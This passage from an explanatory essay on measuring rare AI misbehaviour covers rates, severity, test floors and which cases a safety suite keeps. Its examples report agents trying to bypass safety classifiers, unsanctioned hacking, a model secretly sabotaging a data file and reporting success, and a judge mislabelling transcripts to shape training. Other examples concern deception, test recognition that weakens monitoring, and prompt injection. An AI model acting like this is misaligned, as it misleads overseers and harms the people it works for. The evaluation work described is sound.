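| Behaviours nobody has listed | No | Yes, if they are common enough and an auditor notices them |
| Main source of large errors in the tests | Too few high scores, or a missing kind of prompt | Differences between the simulation and the live product |

A developer with access to real traffic should use simulation for behaviours expected to occur more than about once in 100,000 replies, and report the unchanged-rate forecast alongside the result. An extreme-value forecast is more useful for a severe behaviour that never appears in the simulation, such as giving instructions for a weapon.

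The developer can take the prompts for that forecast from real conversations, which reduces the risk that the model will recognise them as tests. However, most prompts will produce no cases of the behaviour in 100 runs, and a measured probability of zero has no finite score. When fewer than ten prompts gave a nonzero result, Jones and colleagues increased the runs per prompt from 100 to 500. For rarer behaviours, evaluators would need importance sampling or another indirect method to obtain ten usable scores, and any error in those estimates would affect the fitted line.

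## Reporting the tail of the distribution

Most readers learn about a rare behaviour from a single figure in a system card, the document in which a developer describes a new model's abilities and safety tests. In its card for Claude Opus 5 (2026), Anthropic reports that during internal use the model occasionally tried to bypass safety classifiers or network restrictions, and more rarely tried to access a service illegitimately. This happened in fewer than 0.01% of monitored completions. If a completion is a single response, an agent may produce hundreds of them in one task. With 200 completions per task and every attempt in a different task, a rate of 0.01% would mean an attempt in about 2% of tasks.

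Readers also need to know how the developer defined an attempt and whether blocked attempts count. A report should give the number of prompts and runs, the method for choosing the prompts, an interval around the rate, and the judge's error rates. It should also include a few full transcripts, which are the best guide to how bad the cases were and let readers check whether the definition fits what the model did.

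### What counts as one case

The *Incident Report* (2026) from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, shows how much a result can depend on whether actions or runs are counted. AISI ran a hacking exercise 122 times across seven models and found 19 unsanctioned actions against real people and organisations, which occurred in only 10 of the runs. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of the actions, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two in a single run.

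| | Mythos 5 | GPT-5.6 Sol | All seven models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Runs | 43 | 35 | 122 |
| Unsanctioned actions | 17 | 2 | 19 |
| Actions per 100 runs | 40 | 6 | 16 |
| Runs with at least one | 9 (21%) | 1 (3%) | 10 (8%) |

Mythos 5 looks about seven times worse than Sol by either measure, but the evidence is weaker when runs are the unit of analysis. Chance alone would then produce a gap this large about 2% of the time, compared with about 0.2% if the 19 actions were independent.

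AISI states that the 19 cases "were not separate incidents" and came mainly from one sustained line of activity by a single agent. The runs were not independent either, because one agent left material online that agents in later runs found and used. The usual 95% interval for 10 runs in 122 is about 4% to 15%, which is too narrow if several of the ten share a cause.

The 8% figure also comes from unusual conditions. AISI had switched off the developers' safeguards against hacking and given the agents open internet access. Errors in some task instructions also led agents to believe that no legitimate solution existed. AISI says it can't yet tell how likely the behaviour is elsewhere.

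A report can easily give the number of bad actions, which matters to whoever has to clean up afterwards, and the share of runs with at least one, which helps people decide whether to start another run. It can also give the number of separate episodes. For long tasks it should include the average number of steps per run, because an agent that works ten times as long has more chances to misbehave.

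### Curves, quantiles and the worst share

A rate treats all cases alike. If the judge grades each run for harm, say from 0 to 100, evaluators can show how the rate changes with severity:

exceedance(t) = P(harm of a run ≥ t)

The share of runs that score at or above a threshold t estimates the probability of a score that high. Eshra and colleagues define their measure of tail risk this way, always relative to a stated set of prompts. Plotting this share for every threshold gives an exceedance curve. Each point is a proportion, so it needs the same kind of uncertainty interval as any other proportion based on a small count.

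A high quantile turns the question round and gives the harm that only a small share of runs exceed. For a share α such as 99%,

q(α) = the smallest h for which P(harm ≤ h) ≥ α

The third summary comes from finance, where analysts call it conditional value at risk. It is the average over the worst share β of outcomes. If the harms run from the highest, h₁, to the lowest, hₙ, and m = βn is a whole number, then

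average of the worst share = (h₁ + h₂ + … + h_m) / m

If βn is not a whole number, the next run counts for the remaining fraction.

Two hypothetical models are each run 1,000 times. Model E causes no harm in 990 runs and scores 80 for harm in each of the other ten. Model F scores 0.8 in every run, which is also Model E's average.

| Summary | Model E | Model F |
|---|---|---|
| Mean | 0.8 | 0.8 |
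| Runs with harm of 50 or more | 1% | 0% |
| 99th percentile | 0 | 0.8 |
| 99.5th percentile | 80 | 0.8 |
| Average of the worst 1% | 80 | 0.8 |
| Average of the worst 5% | 16 | 0.8 |

The area under an exceedance curve is the mean. Model E's curve is a long strip 1% high, and model F's is a shorter, taller block with the same area, so their means are equal.

The 99th percentile makes E look safer than F because exactly 99% of E's runs did no harm. One more harmful run would raise E's 99th percentile from 0 to 80. Quantiles are therefore a poor summary of a behaviour whose rate is close to the share of runs above the chosen percentile, and evaluators rarely know that rate beforehand.

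The average of the worst share doesn't jump like this, but it depends on β. Model E's worst 5% of runs average 16, which is its mean divided by 0.05. Whenever all the harmful runs fit inside the worst share, this average is the mean divided by β, so it gives no information beyond the mean. A smaller β avoids the problem but uses fewer runs, and the worst 0.1% of 1,000 runs is only one run.

Small samples also make the worst share look too mild. If E's true rate of severe harm is 1%, fresh batches of 1,000 runs would give a worst-1% average of about 70 instead of 80. This is because the worst 1% includes harmless runs when a batch has fewer than ten severe cases, but still averages only 80 when it has more than ten. Judging errors have the opposite effect. If the judge wrongly scored one of F's runs 80, the mean would rise only from 0.80 to 0.88, but the worst-1% average would rise from 0.8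 to 8.7. People should therefore read every run that enters the worst share.

The exceedance curve is the best of the three to publish, as a table of counts at each severity level, because readers can calculate the others from it. If a decision needs a single number, evaluators can add the average of the worst share β, with β fixed before the test.

### Multiplying frequency by severity

Organisations often rank risks by multiplying how often each outcome occurs by how bad it is:

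expected harm per run = Σ rate of outcome × severity of outcome

Multiplying a behaviour's frequency by its severity can change which model looks safer. *Section 4a*, a set of notes on Anthropic's system card for Claude Mythos Preview, quotes Anthropic as calling it the company's best-aligned model so far and also the one that probably poses the greatest alignment-related risk. A more capable model can do more damage on the rare occasions when it misbehaves. If it misbehaves a tenth as often as its predecessor but does 30 times as much damage each time, its expected harm is three times as high.

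The main objection is that the severity scale then determines the result. Suppose a rude reply has a severity of 1, and model G gives 200 rude replies and one set of dangerous instructions in 10,000 runs, while model H gives 50 rude replies and three sets of dangerous instructions.

| Severity of dangerous instructions | Model G, total harm | Model H, total harm |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 210 | 80 |
| 75 | 275 | 275 |
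| 100 | 300 | 350 |
| 1,000 | 1,200 | 3,050 |

H is much safer on a ten-point scale, but G is much safer on a hundred-point scale. Nobody can measure whether dangerous instructions are 10 or 1,000 times as bad as rudeness. Many judges' scores also aren't meant to be multiplied, because they only rank transcripts. A transcript scored 8 is more harmful than one scored 4, but not necessarily twice as harmful.

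The objection to the severity scale is right, but leaving severity out is worse, because a plain count gives rudeness and dangerous instructions equal weight. Evaluators can instead publish the break-even point, the severity ratio at which the two models score equally. On these counts, anyone who thinks dangerous instructions are more than 75 times as bad as a rude reply should prefer G. The counts are weak evidence, though, since a split at least as uneven as three to one would occur by chance about 63% of the time.

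If one model's exceedance curve is never above the other's, its expected harm is no higher than the other's on any scale that keeps the outcomes in the same order. How much worse the severe cases are affects the comparison only when the curves cross, as G's and H's do.

### What current tools and system cards report

Anthropic's *Petri* (2025) introduced an open-source tool that searches for many kinds of misbehaviour at once. An auditor model follows a written instruction, called a seed, to set up a scenario and question the model under test. A judge then scores the transcript on 36 default dimensions. Every Claude model since Sonnet 4.5 has been tested with Petri, and Anthropic has since handed its development to Meridian Labs, an evaluation non-profit.

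In Anthropic's *Petri 2.0* (2026), two auditors each ran 181 seeds on every model, and three judges scored each model's 362 transcripts, giving 1,086 scores per dimension. The results are averages from 0 to 1 with 95% intervals. Anthropic warns that their absolute size depends on how many seeds could elicit the behaviour, which it calls "largely arbitrary". Suppose only five seeds can elicit it, and a model scores 1 on those and 0 on the rest. Its average would be 0.045 on the original 111 seeds and 0.028 on the current 181, even though the model had not changed.

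Comparisons between models on the same seeds are more informative, as Anthropic says. But the 1,086 scores are not independent, since three judges read each transcript and two auditors used each seed. A change in the scenarios can also look like a change in the model. When the team made scenarios more realistic, several models' scores for taking drastic action unprompted fell, and the transcripts suggested that some models had missed the less obvious opportunities. A report should therefore give the number of runs in which the model noticed an opportunity to misbehave.

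Averages are especially hard to interpret when a behaviour is rare. According to *Automated Behavioral Audit*, part of the notes on the Mythos Preview card, the model averaged about 1.4 for misaligned behaviour on a scale from 1 to 10. That average could come from 40% of transcripts scoring 2 and the rest 1 or, far more worryingly, from 4.4% scoring 10 and the rest 1.

Bloom (Gupta, Fronsdal and colleagues, 2025), a tool Anthropic has now built into Petri, comes closer to reporting the tail. It takes one behaviour, writes many scenarios to elicit it, and scores each run from 1 to 10 for how strongly the behaviour appeared. The headline figure, the elicitation rate, is the share of runs scoring 7 or more, which is one point on an exceedance curve. The team published rates for four behaviours on 16 models, with three suites of 100 runs for each pairing of behaviour and model.

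Bloom's error bars show the standard deviation between the three suites, which, like the normal interval, shrinks to zero if no run shows the behaviour. A model with a true rate of 0.5% would still produce 300 clean runs about 22% of the time. Bloom's simulated user also keeps trying until it succeeds or runs out of turns, so the measured rate depends on how many turns are allowed. The team sensibly asks people to cite Bloom's results together with the configuration that produced them. In one test of how models favour themselves, changing the evaluator's reasoning effort altered the ranking of the models considerably.

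Bloom's best judge, Claude Opus 4.1, had a rank correlation of 0.86 with human scores on 40 transcripts covering 12 behaviours, and agreed with people most often at the two ends of the scale. This is good evidence for using it to compare common behaviours, but 40 transcripts is too small a sample to tell whether the judge wrongly flags one clean run in 100 or one in 1,000.

For jailbreaks, OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports the share of cases in which the model stays safe through all n attempts, so readers can see how protection weakens as attackers keep trying. It also reports that the model's resistance to prompt injections, which are malicious instructions hidden in material that an agent reads, rose from 96.23% to 99.79%. When success is close to 100%, a report should show failure rates because they make the size of such a change clearer. In this case, the failure rate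 fell by a factor of 18, from 3.77% to 0.21%, while resistance rose by less than four percentage points.

The card's summary also says that, in a simulation of more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, Astra received roughly half as many flags for higher-severity misbehaviour as GPT-5.6 Sol. Reports should give the counts behind such a ratio, because they determine how easily chance could explain it. If both models were equally likely to be flagged, a split at least as uneven as four flags to two, in either direction, would occur 69% of the time, whereas one at least as uneven as 40 to 20 would occur only about 1% of the time.

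How often a model is flagged also depends on what the monitor can detect. OpenAI reports in the same card that Astra is less likely than Sol to put incriminating information in its written reasoning. If the monitor relied on that reasoning and caught half as large a share of Astra's cases as of Sol's, Astra would be flagged half as often even if the two models misbehaved equally often.

In a related criticism, quoted by the AI news site Transformer, the outside evaluator Apollo Research said that Astra's low rates of misbehaviour "do not provide substantial evidence" about its alignment either way, because Astra so often recognised that it was being tested. Six days after publishing the card, OpenAI added a warning that an absence of observed failures doesn't establish reliability, and that readers should consider that absence alongside the findings on test recognition. OpenAI thereby concedes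 much of Apollo's point, but it still describes Astra as better aligned than Sol.

*Benchmark for general-purpose AI chat model*, from the industry consortium MLCommons, describes AILuminate, which sends chat systems prompts covering 12 hazards, counts the replies that violate its standard, and converts the violation rate into a grade. Most grades compare this rate with that of a reference built from the two safest open models with fewer than 15 billion parameters. The last column shows what these grades would mean if the reference violated the standard in 2% of replies.

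| Grade | Rule | With a 2% reference |
|---|---|---|
| Poor | More than 3 times the reference rate | Above 6% |
| Fair | More than 1.5 times | Above 3%, up to 6% |
| Good | Between 0.5 and 1.5 times | 1% to 3% |
| Very Good | Less than 0.5 times | Below 1% |
| Excellent | Below 0.1% of replies | Below 0.1% |

Grades are easy to understand, but a system's grade can fall even if the system doesn't change. If the reference's violation rate fell from 2% to 1%, a system with a steady rate of 0.8% would drop from Very Good to Good. A system can also earn the top grade by chance. That grade requires a rate below 0.1%, which on 1,000 prompts means no violations, and a system with a true rate of 0.15% would have none 22% of the time. MLCommons says that its results vary considerably and that a good grade means only that the benchmark found no critical weakness, not that the system is safe.

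### One score or separate minimums

A composite score combines results for several behaviours, usually as a weighted average. It is convenient for ranking models and tracking progress, but good results on one behaviour can hide bad results on another. Suppose a system had no violations on 11 of AILuminate's 12 hazards and a 1% violation rate on the other, indiscriminate weapons. With the same number of prompts for each hazard, its overall rate would be 0.083%, low enough for a grade of Excellent. To avoid hiding such results, AILuminate also publishes a grade for each hazard.

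A stricter approach sets a minimum standard, or floor, for each behaviour. Hsu, Bankhwal and colleagues (2026), in *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services*, propose this in a working draft on AI agents at banks. Each agent would have a profile stating what it may do, under what controls, and with what evidence. One failed safety floor would block the profile, however good the agent's average performance. For a rare behaviour, a floor can take the form

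upper limit on the behaviour's rate < highest acceptable rate

Using the upper limit instead of the observed rate prevents a model from passing merely because the test was small.

A good model can also fail a floor by chance, especially when a suite has many floors. Suppose a suite has 20, each requiring evidence at the 95% level that a behaviour occurs in less than 1% of runs. With 300 runs per behaviour, a model passes a floor only if the behaviour never occurs in those runs. A model whose true rate is 0.1% for every behaviour, a tenth of the limit, would pass any one floor 74% of the time but all 20 only about once in 400 attempts.

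More runs largely solve this problem. With 1,000 runs per behaviour, a model can show up to four cases and still meet the same standard. The good model would then pass all 20 floors about 93% of the time, while a model with a true rate of 1% for one of the behaviours would pass that floor only about 3% of the time. Evaluators who can't do the extra runs should set fewer floors.

Floors make most sense for behaviours that good conduct elsewhere could not offset, such as helping with weapons or destroying a user's data. For milder faults, a composite score is a reasonable summary if the separate results are reported with it. Setting a floor also requires judging severity, because somebody has to decide that a 1% rate is acceptable for one behaviour and 0.01% for another. But that judgement is easier to see and dispute than a weight inside an average.

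### A report entry for one behaviour

The entry below is for an invented office agent that sometimes sends company files to outsiders.

| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Behaviour | The agent sends a company file to an outside address that the user has not approved. Blocked attempts count; unsent drafts do not. |
| System | Model version 2.3 in agent software 1.8, with default sampling settings and safety filters on |
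| Prompts and runs | 3,000 tasks, one run each, chosen at random from past tasks that gave access to both files and email |
| Unit | A run with at least one such attempt |
| Result | 6 of 3,000 runs, or 0.20% (95% interval 0.07% to 0.44%), with 11 attempts in total |
| Judge | A model flagged 41 runs. Two people read all 41 and confirmed 6. They found no cases in 500 random unflagged runs, which leaves room for about 16 missed cases among all unflagged runs. |
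| Reruns | 50 new runs of each of the six prompts showed the behaviour 47, 3, 1, 0, 0 and 0 times. |
| Severity scale, set before testing | 10: harmless file. 40: confidential business document. 80: customers' personal data. |
| Exceedance | 10 or more: 6 runs (0.20%). 40 or more: 3 runs (0.10%). 80 or more: 1 run (0.03%). |
| Average of the worst 0.1% | 53, from three runs |
| Provoking prompts, reported separately | 22 of 400 runs, on prompts that testers wrote to cause the behaviour |
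| Signs of test recognition | The agent's reasoning mentioned a test in 14 of the 3,000 runs, none of them among the six. |
| Floor | The upper 95% limit for severity 80 or more must be below 0.1%. Not met: the limit is 0.16%. |
| Transcripts | All six confirmed cases and five false flags, with personal details removed |
| Valid until | The model, agent software, tools or filters change |

The interval accounts for chance variation in the number of confirmed cases, which was six, but not for cases the judge may have missed. If the judge missed 16, the observed rate would be about 0.73%.

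The agent misses the floor because of a single run. Without that run, the upper limit would have been just under 0.1%, so readers should be able to examine its transcript. After a repair, the developer should use fresh prompts and set the number of runs in advance, because adding runs to the old test until the limit falls below 0.1% would give the agent extra chances to pass by luck.

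## Choosing which behaviours a suite keeps and how they count

Rare behaviours need far more runs than common ones, and every suite has a limited budget. Suppose evaluators want to know which of two models has the higher rate. For an 80% chance of finding a difference that is significant at the 5% level, they need about

n = [1.96 · √(2p̄(1 − p̄)) + 0.84 · √(p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂))]² / (p₁ − p₂)²

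independent runs of each model, where p₁ and p₂ are the true rates and p̄ is their average.

| True rates | Runs per model |
|---|---|
| 30% and 60% | 42 |
| 5% and 10% | 435 |
| 1% and 2% | about 2,300 |
| 0.1% and 0.2% | about 23,500 |

In every row, the higher rate is twice the lower one, and for small rates the number of runs needed is roughly 23 divided by the lower rate. The 2,300 runs needed for one behaviour with a lower rate of 1% would be enough for 55 behaviours with rates like those in the top row.

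Leaking customers' data once in 1,000 tasks may matter more than anything an agent does half the time, and developers have often already noticed and fixed the frequent failures. But evaluators who judged every prompt by how efficiently it ranks models would drop the rare behaviours first.

### How item selection removes rare behaviours

Most research on choosing test items concerns common results. Heineman, Hofmann and colleagues (2025), in *Signal and Noise*, compared how well a benchmark separates models with how much its scores fluctuate late in training:

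signal = (highest score − lowest score) / mean score, across a group of models

noise = standard deviation / mean score, across the last checkpoints of one model

One study used small models trained on 25 datasets to test whether the better of two datasets for a small model was also the better one for a model with a billion parameters. Across benchmarks, the signal-to-noise ratio had a correlation of 0.79 with the share of dataset pairs that kept their order. Using only 16 of the subjects in MMLU gave a higher ratio than the whole test and improved this share by 2.6%.

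Low ratios may also point to faulty questions. Of the 20 MMLU subjects with errors in at least 5% of their questions, ten were among the 20 subjects with the lowest ratios. Chance alone would put about seven there, since MMLU has 57 subjects, so the overlap is only modest evidence.

A safety suite may have no substitute for a noisy prompt about leaking data, whereas a test of general knowledge can drop noisy items because other questions test the same knowledge. The ratio is also misleading for rare behaviours, because chance inflates the gap between the highest and lowest scores. If ten models all had the same true rate of 1%, 300 runs of each would still produce an average gap of about 1.7 percentage points, which looks like a strong signal.

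A finer measure can sometimes make a noisy item usable. When Heineman's team scored MBPP, a programming benchmark, by the probability that a model gave to the correct answer, the signal-to-noise ratio rose from 2.0 to 41.8, and the share of model pairs ranked in the right order rose from 68% to 95%. Evaluators can do something similar for a rare behaviour by measuring the probability that a model produces a fixed sentence, as Jones and colleagues did, though this misses every other way of misbehaving.

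Item response theory, which test designers developed for exams, leads to the same preference for common results. Its usual form adds a discrimination *a* to the model that Polo and colleagues used, so that an ability θ and a difficulty b give a probability of passing of P = 1/(1 + exp(−a(θ − b))). One run then provides this much information about θ:

information = a² · P(1 − P)

The value is highest when P is 50%. If a model fails a prompt in 1% of runs, one run of that prompt provides about a twenty-fifth as much information as one run of an equally discriminating prompt that the model fails half the time.

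High discrimination could make up for this. *Efficient Safety Benchmarking via Item Response Theory* (2026) found a few highly discriminating items among many weak ones in WMDP-Bio, SafetyBench and AIR-Bench 2024, and much more uniform items in SimpleSafety. But *Item Response Theory for AI Safety* (2026) warns that when an item divides the tested models perfectly, the estimate of its discrimination never settles on a finite value, and that this risk is greater with few models. A rare behaviour can easily produce such a split. If the behaviour appears at random in one of ten models, there is a one-in-ten chance that it is the model with the lowest θ, and the prompt will then look like a perfect discriminator.

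The formula also measures only information about θ, a general trait. A prompt can be nearly useless for estimating θ and still be the only one that reveals a particular failure.

Some filters remove such prompts before anyone fits a statistical model. *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory* (2026), which looks for wrongly labelled questions, discards items that all the ordinary language models answered identically, then fits its ability scale only to items that agree well enough with the rest of the benchmark. In one set of 375 items, 83 failed the first filter and 141 more failed the agreement test, leaving 151. This is reasonable for finding wrong labels, since an item that contradicts all the others is often broken. But if ten models each run a prompt once and each has a 1% chance of misbehaving, there is about a 90% chance that all ten will behave well and the first filter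 will discard the prompt.

A suite that keeps only the prompts that fail on every rerun can miss most of the behaviour it was built to detect. Suppose that, in a set of 1,000 prompts, five trigger a false claim every time, 400 trigger it in 2% of runs and the rest never do. The overall rate is 1.3%, but the evaluators keep only the five reliable triggers. When the developer repairs those five, the false-claim rate on the suite falls from 100% to zero. On the original 1,000 prompts it falls only to 0.8%, so the suite misses the more than 60% of false claims that remain.

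### Three policies for a case that may not repeat

The previous section's invented office agent sent company files to outsiders on six prompts. In 50 reruns of each, the behaviour returned 47, 3, 1, 0, 0 and 0 times. Suppose the most serious case, which involved customers' personal data, came from one of the three prompts where the behaviour never returned.

A suite can drop any behaviour that does not repeat. Developers can't easily debug a failure that nobody can reproduce, or tell whether a repair has worked. The failure may not have been real, and dropping it saves money because each retest would probably find nothing. But this policy would drop three of the six cases, including the worst one, and each of the prompts behind them could still fail about 6% of the time despite 50 clean reruns.

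Another policy is to keep every confirmed occurrence as a finding. The case for this is strongest when the harm is severe and very rare. If a behaviour occurs once in 10,000 runs, a suite of 3,000 runs has a 26% chance of catching it at least once but less than a 4% chance of catching it at least twice. Evaluators who required a second occurrence would discard about 86% of their detections. As Kaur argues, even one reproduced failure shows that the behaviour is possible.

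The weakness of this policy is that testers find more cases when they search harder. If they add the prompt from each new case to the scored set, the average also rises with every search, even if the model stays the same.

The remaining option is to run two tracks. A scored core uses a fixed set of prompts to test behaviours that are common enough for comparing models. A separate register lists confirmed rare cases, each with its transcript, severity and rerun counts, and these are left out of the average score. This is the best of the three options, because ranking models and discovering failures need different data. It works only if someone is required to respond to the register. Otherwise a developer could publish a good core score and leave the worst findings in an appendix.

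### Why the discovery run can't measure the rate

Suppose a suite has 1,000 prompts, and the model has a 1% chance of misbehaving on each. It will misbehave on about ten of them in the first run. If evaluators keep those ten and discard the rest, the first test gives a rate of 100%. Fresh runs of those prompts will give a rate of about 1%, and a single new run of each will most likely show no misbehaviour. A developer who changed the model between the two tests might well attribute the drop to that change.

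This drop is called regression to the mean. Evaluators picked the ten prompts partly or wholly because of chance results, which do not carry over to new runs. The size of the drop depends on how much the prompts' underlying rates differ. If ten of the 1,000 prompts had a 50% rate and the other 990 had 0.5%, about ten prompts would again show the behaviour on the first run, but fresh runs of those prompts would show it about 25% of the time. The discovery runs look the same in both cases, so evaluators need new runs to distinguish them.

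The reason follows from the selection itself. Let p be a prompt's elicitation probability. If evaluators keep the prompt only when its first run shows the behaviour, then

P(first run shows the behaviour, given that they kept the prompt) = 1

whatever p is. The first run would look the same for a p of 1% as for a p of 99%, so on a kept prompt it provides no information about p. If evaluators average it with n fresh runs anyway, the expected result is

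(1 + np) / (n + 1) = p + (1 − p)/(n + 1)

The last term is the bias. With a true rate of 1%, the average is 10% after ten fresh runs and 2% after 99. Leaving out the discovery run removes the bias.

Evaluators should therefore never use the same run both to select a prompt and to measure that prompt's rate. They can still use the discovery runs to estimate the rate over the whole original set, as long as they count all 1,000 runs, so that ten cases give a rate of 1%.

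Williams and colleagues search their simulated replies for new kinds of misbehaviour and then measure rates on the same replies. This seems to break the rule, but because they count every reply, it biases a rate only if the behaviour was added to the list because it happened to appear unusually often. Suppose an auditor notices any pattern that appears at least ten times. A behaviour with an expected count of 100 would be noticed anyway, so its measured rate is fair. One with an expected count of five would reach ten only about 3% of the time, and in those cases its count would average almost 11, more than twice the expected number.

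Fresh runs do not remove every selection effect. Suppose ten prompts reliably trigger the behaviour in each of two models, with no overlap, and the testers searched only the older model. On the prompts they found, the older model will fail on every run and the newer one will never fail. OpenAI's hard prompts, which came from earlier models' failures, have a similar weakness. A fair comparison needs either prompts chosen without regard to either model's failures or an equally thorough search of both models.

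### What one striking case can show

Selection also matters in a dispute over whether single cases are evidence that a model has aims of its own. In *Lessons from a Chimp*, Summerfield, Luettgau and colleagues at AISI (2025) criticised research on scheming, which they define as covertly and strategically pursuing misaligned goals. They compared this research with attempts in the 1970s to teach apes language. Researchers were impressed when a chimpanzee called Washoe saw a swan and signed "water bird", but they hadn't counted how often apt combinations would occur by chance. When the psychologist Herb Terrace recorded every exchange with another chimpanzee, Nim, he found that the trainers had been prompting the signs without realising it.

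One modern example from Summerfield and colleagues is the famous story that GPT-4 deceived a worker hired through the website TaskRabbit into solving a test meant to keep out computers. Fewer people know that a researcher had suggested using TaskRabbit and had done the browsing for the model. Summerfield and colleagues accept that such stories can illustrate a risk, but recommend also reporting how often the behaviour occurred and in what circumstances.

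They compare a single case to a tennis player wrongly calling an opponent's serve out, which may be cheating or an honest mistake. Only a pattern can settle which. How strongly a wrong call suggests cheating also depends on how it was selected. Suppose an honest player wrongly calls 2% of good serves out and a cheat 20%. A wrong call on a randomly chosen good serve is ten times as likely from the cheat. But over 100 good serves, an honest player has an 87% chance of making at least one wrong call, so a spectator who reports only that there was one has given almost no evidence of cheating. Counting all the wrong calls would probably settle the matter, since an honest player should make about two and a cheat about 20.

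Defenders of single cases reply that one example can prove that a behaviour is possible, even if its rate is unknown. If a developer claims that its model always follows the rules, one genuine violation refutes the claim. A single case can also show that a model has a sophisticated ability, if the behaviour is too complex to be an accident. Summerfield and colleagues themselves quote a team that presented its one example of a model trading on an insider tip as an existence proof, and drew no conclusion about how likely the behaviour was.

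This reply is right about what a model can do, but it does not extend to the model's aims. A claim about aims is a prediction of how the model would act in other situations, and one transcript covers only one. *Model Incrimination* likewise argues that a concerning action can have a harmless cause, such as confusion.

Anthropic's researchers and their collaborators have since moved towards what the critics asked for. In *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026*, Lynch, Hughes and colleagues (2026) searched simulated workplaces for striking failures, then ran each scenario 20 times on a range of models. In one scenario, Gemini 3.1 Pro objected to an experiment at an AI company. It secretly replaced a data file with zeros, reported success, and admitted the change only when a colleague asked directly. Gemini carried out covert sabotage in 11 of 20 runs. Kimi K2.6 did so in one of 20, and ten other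 models did so in none of their 200 combined runs.

These counts rule out a one-off accident. The 95% Wilson interval is 34% to 74% for Gemini and 0% to 16% for a model with no cases in 20 runs. Lynch and colleagues warn against using the results to rank models, mainly because they developed the scenario against a few models, including Gemini 3.1 Pro. The gap between Gemini and the others is too large to be due to chance in this scenario, but it doesn't show which model would sabotage more often in other scenarios. Twelve of Gemini's 20 runs also included a mention that it might be in a test.

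Another of their studies followed up an anecdote with a controlled experiment. While reading transcripts, they noticed that a Claude model acting as a judge seemed to mislabel other models that had refused an instruction on ethical grounds. They then gave judges 18 such transcripts and changed only one sentence, which described how developers would use the labels. Claude Mythos Preview gave the wrong label in 85.6% of calls when the correct label would have trained future models not to refuse, but in only 16.7% when the wrong label would have done so. Because the transcripts were the same, the stated consequence must have caused most of the difference, which no single transcript could have shown.

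Singh, Kroiz and colleagues, in *Why Did My Model Do That?*, used the same approach to investigate motives. They asked Kimi K2.5 to improve an email to investors for a company whose files revealed that its main client used its product to monitor an ethnic minority. The model added a warning about this in 65% of runs. Removing the ethical content from the files cut the rate to 35%, and removing several suspected causes together cut it to about 3%. The model included a warning in 88% of emails to the board but only 23% of those to a regulator, and the team concluded that the recipient's financial stake mattered as well as ethics. In another scenario, DeepSeek R1 deceived the user to stay consistent with earlier behaviour that the researchers had written for it.

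Experiments like these depend on the behaviour being common. Detecting a drop from 65% to 35% takes about 42 runs of each version, but detecting a drop from 0.65% to 0.35% takes about 8,700. When a behaviour is rare, evaluators will often have to act without knowing the motive. They can make the investigation easier by finding a related situation where the behaviour is common, although the cause there may be different. *SchemeArena* (2026) tests, in separate runs, whether agents scheme voluntarily and whether they can carry out a scheme when given guidance.

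The severity of a possible harm should affect how quickly a case leads to precautions, but not the estimate of how likely the harm is. Some people argue that researchers should accept weaker evidence for scheming because it could be catastrophic. Summerfield and colleagues object that the importance of a conclusion shouldn't change how likely anyone thinks it is. A 5% chance remains 5%, but a regulator can reasonably act on it if the harm would be great enough.

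### A rule for admission, promotion and retirement

A register needs entry conditions, or it will fill up with mistakes. *Scheming in the wild* (2026), for example, looks for real incidents in public posts and gives a score of zero to ordinary errors, refusals that the developer intended, extended role-play about consciousness, and behaviour that a user engineered with a jailbreak. For a suite, two people should confirm each case from the full transcript and check that the model's instructions did not ask for the behaviour. Cases that testers provoked with jailbreaks belong in a separate list for misuse.

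After confirming a case, the evaluators run the original prompt 100 more times and 20 new prompts of the same kind ten times each, for a total of 300 fresh runs. The table shows how severity could affect what happens next.

| | Minor | Serious | Extreme |
|---|---|---|---|
| Example | Claims a check it never ran | Sends a confidential file to an outsider | Gives working instructions for a weapon |
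| Admission to the register | A confirmed case and at least one repeat in the 300 runs | A confirmed case | A confirmed case |
| Before release | No action required | The developer repairs it or explains why not | The developer repairs it |
| Retirement | One adequate clean retest | Three in a row | Only by a specific decision |

With this rule, a minor fault with a rate of 1% per run has a 95% chance of entering the register over the 300 runs, and one with a rate of 0.1% has a 26% chance. A serious or extreme fault enters even if nobody sees it again.

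Promotion to the scored core should depend on whether the core can measure the behaviour. With 500 runs per behaviour, the core can detect a doubling in rate from about 5%, so evaluators would write 500 new prompts, run each once, and promote the behaviour if at least 5% of runs show it. The first published score has to come from another fresh batch, because a behaviour with a true rate of 4% would pass the 5% bar about 15% of the time, and its measured rate would then always be too high. If the rate falls well below 5% in later models, the behaviour should return to the register rather than disappear from the suite.

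A clean retest counts towards retiring a prompt only if the old model would probably have failed the same retest. For a small failure rate p, the rule of three gives about 3/p runs. Evaluators should use the lower end of the confidence interval for p, because the measured rate may be too high. For the office agent's prompts where the behaviour recurred in 47, 3 and 1 of 50 runs, the lower ends are 83%, 1.3% and 0.05%, so adequate retests would take 2, about 240 and about 5,900 runs. For the prompts where it never recurred, the lower end is zero, so no number of clean runs can justify retiring them.

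For those prompts, and for others that are expensive to retest, the decision comes down to cost. Retesting n runs at a cost of c each is worthwhile if

n · c < (chance that the behaviour is present) × (chance that the retest finds it) × (cost of the harm avoided)

Suppose a run costs $2, there is a 5% chance that an update has brought the behaviour back, and the retest would find it 95% of the time if it had returned. A retest with 240 runs is worthwhile if finding the fault would prevent more than about $10,000 of harm. With 5,900 runs, the threshold rises to about $250,000. A leak of customers' data could easily justify the larger test, but a false claim about a routine check probably couldn't. The probabilities will usually be guesses, but evaluators can still use the formula to decide which entries to retest first.

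Developers may also train a model on the registered prompts, which could make it pass those prompts without fixing the underlying fault. Evaluators should keep some of the related prompts private, and retire an entry only once the model also passes those.
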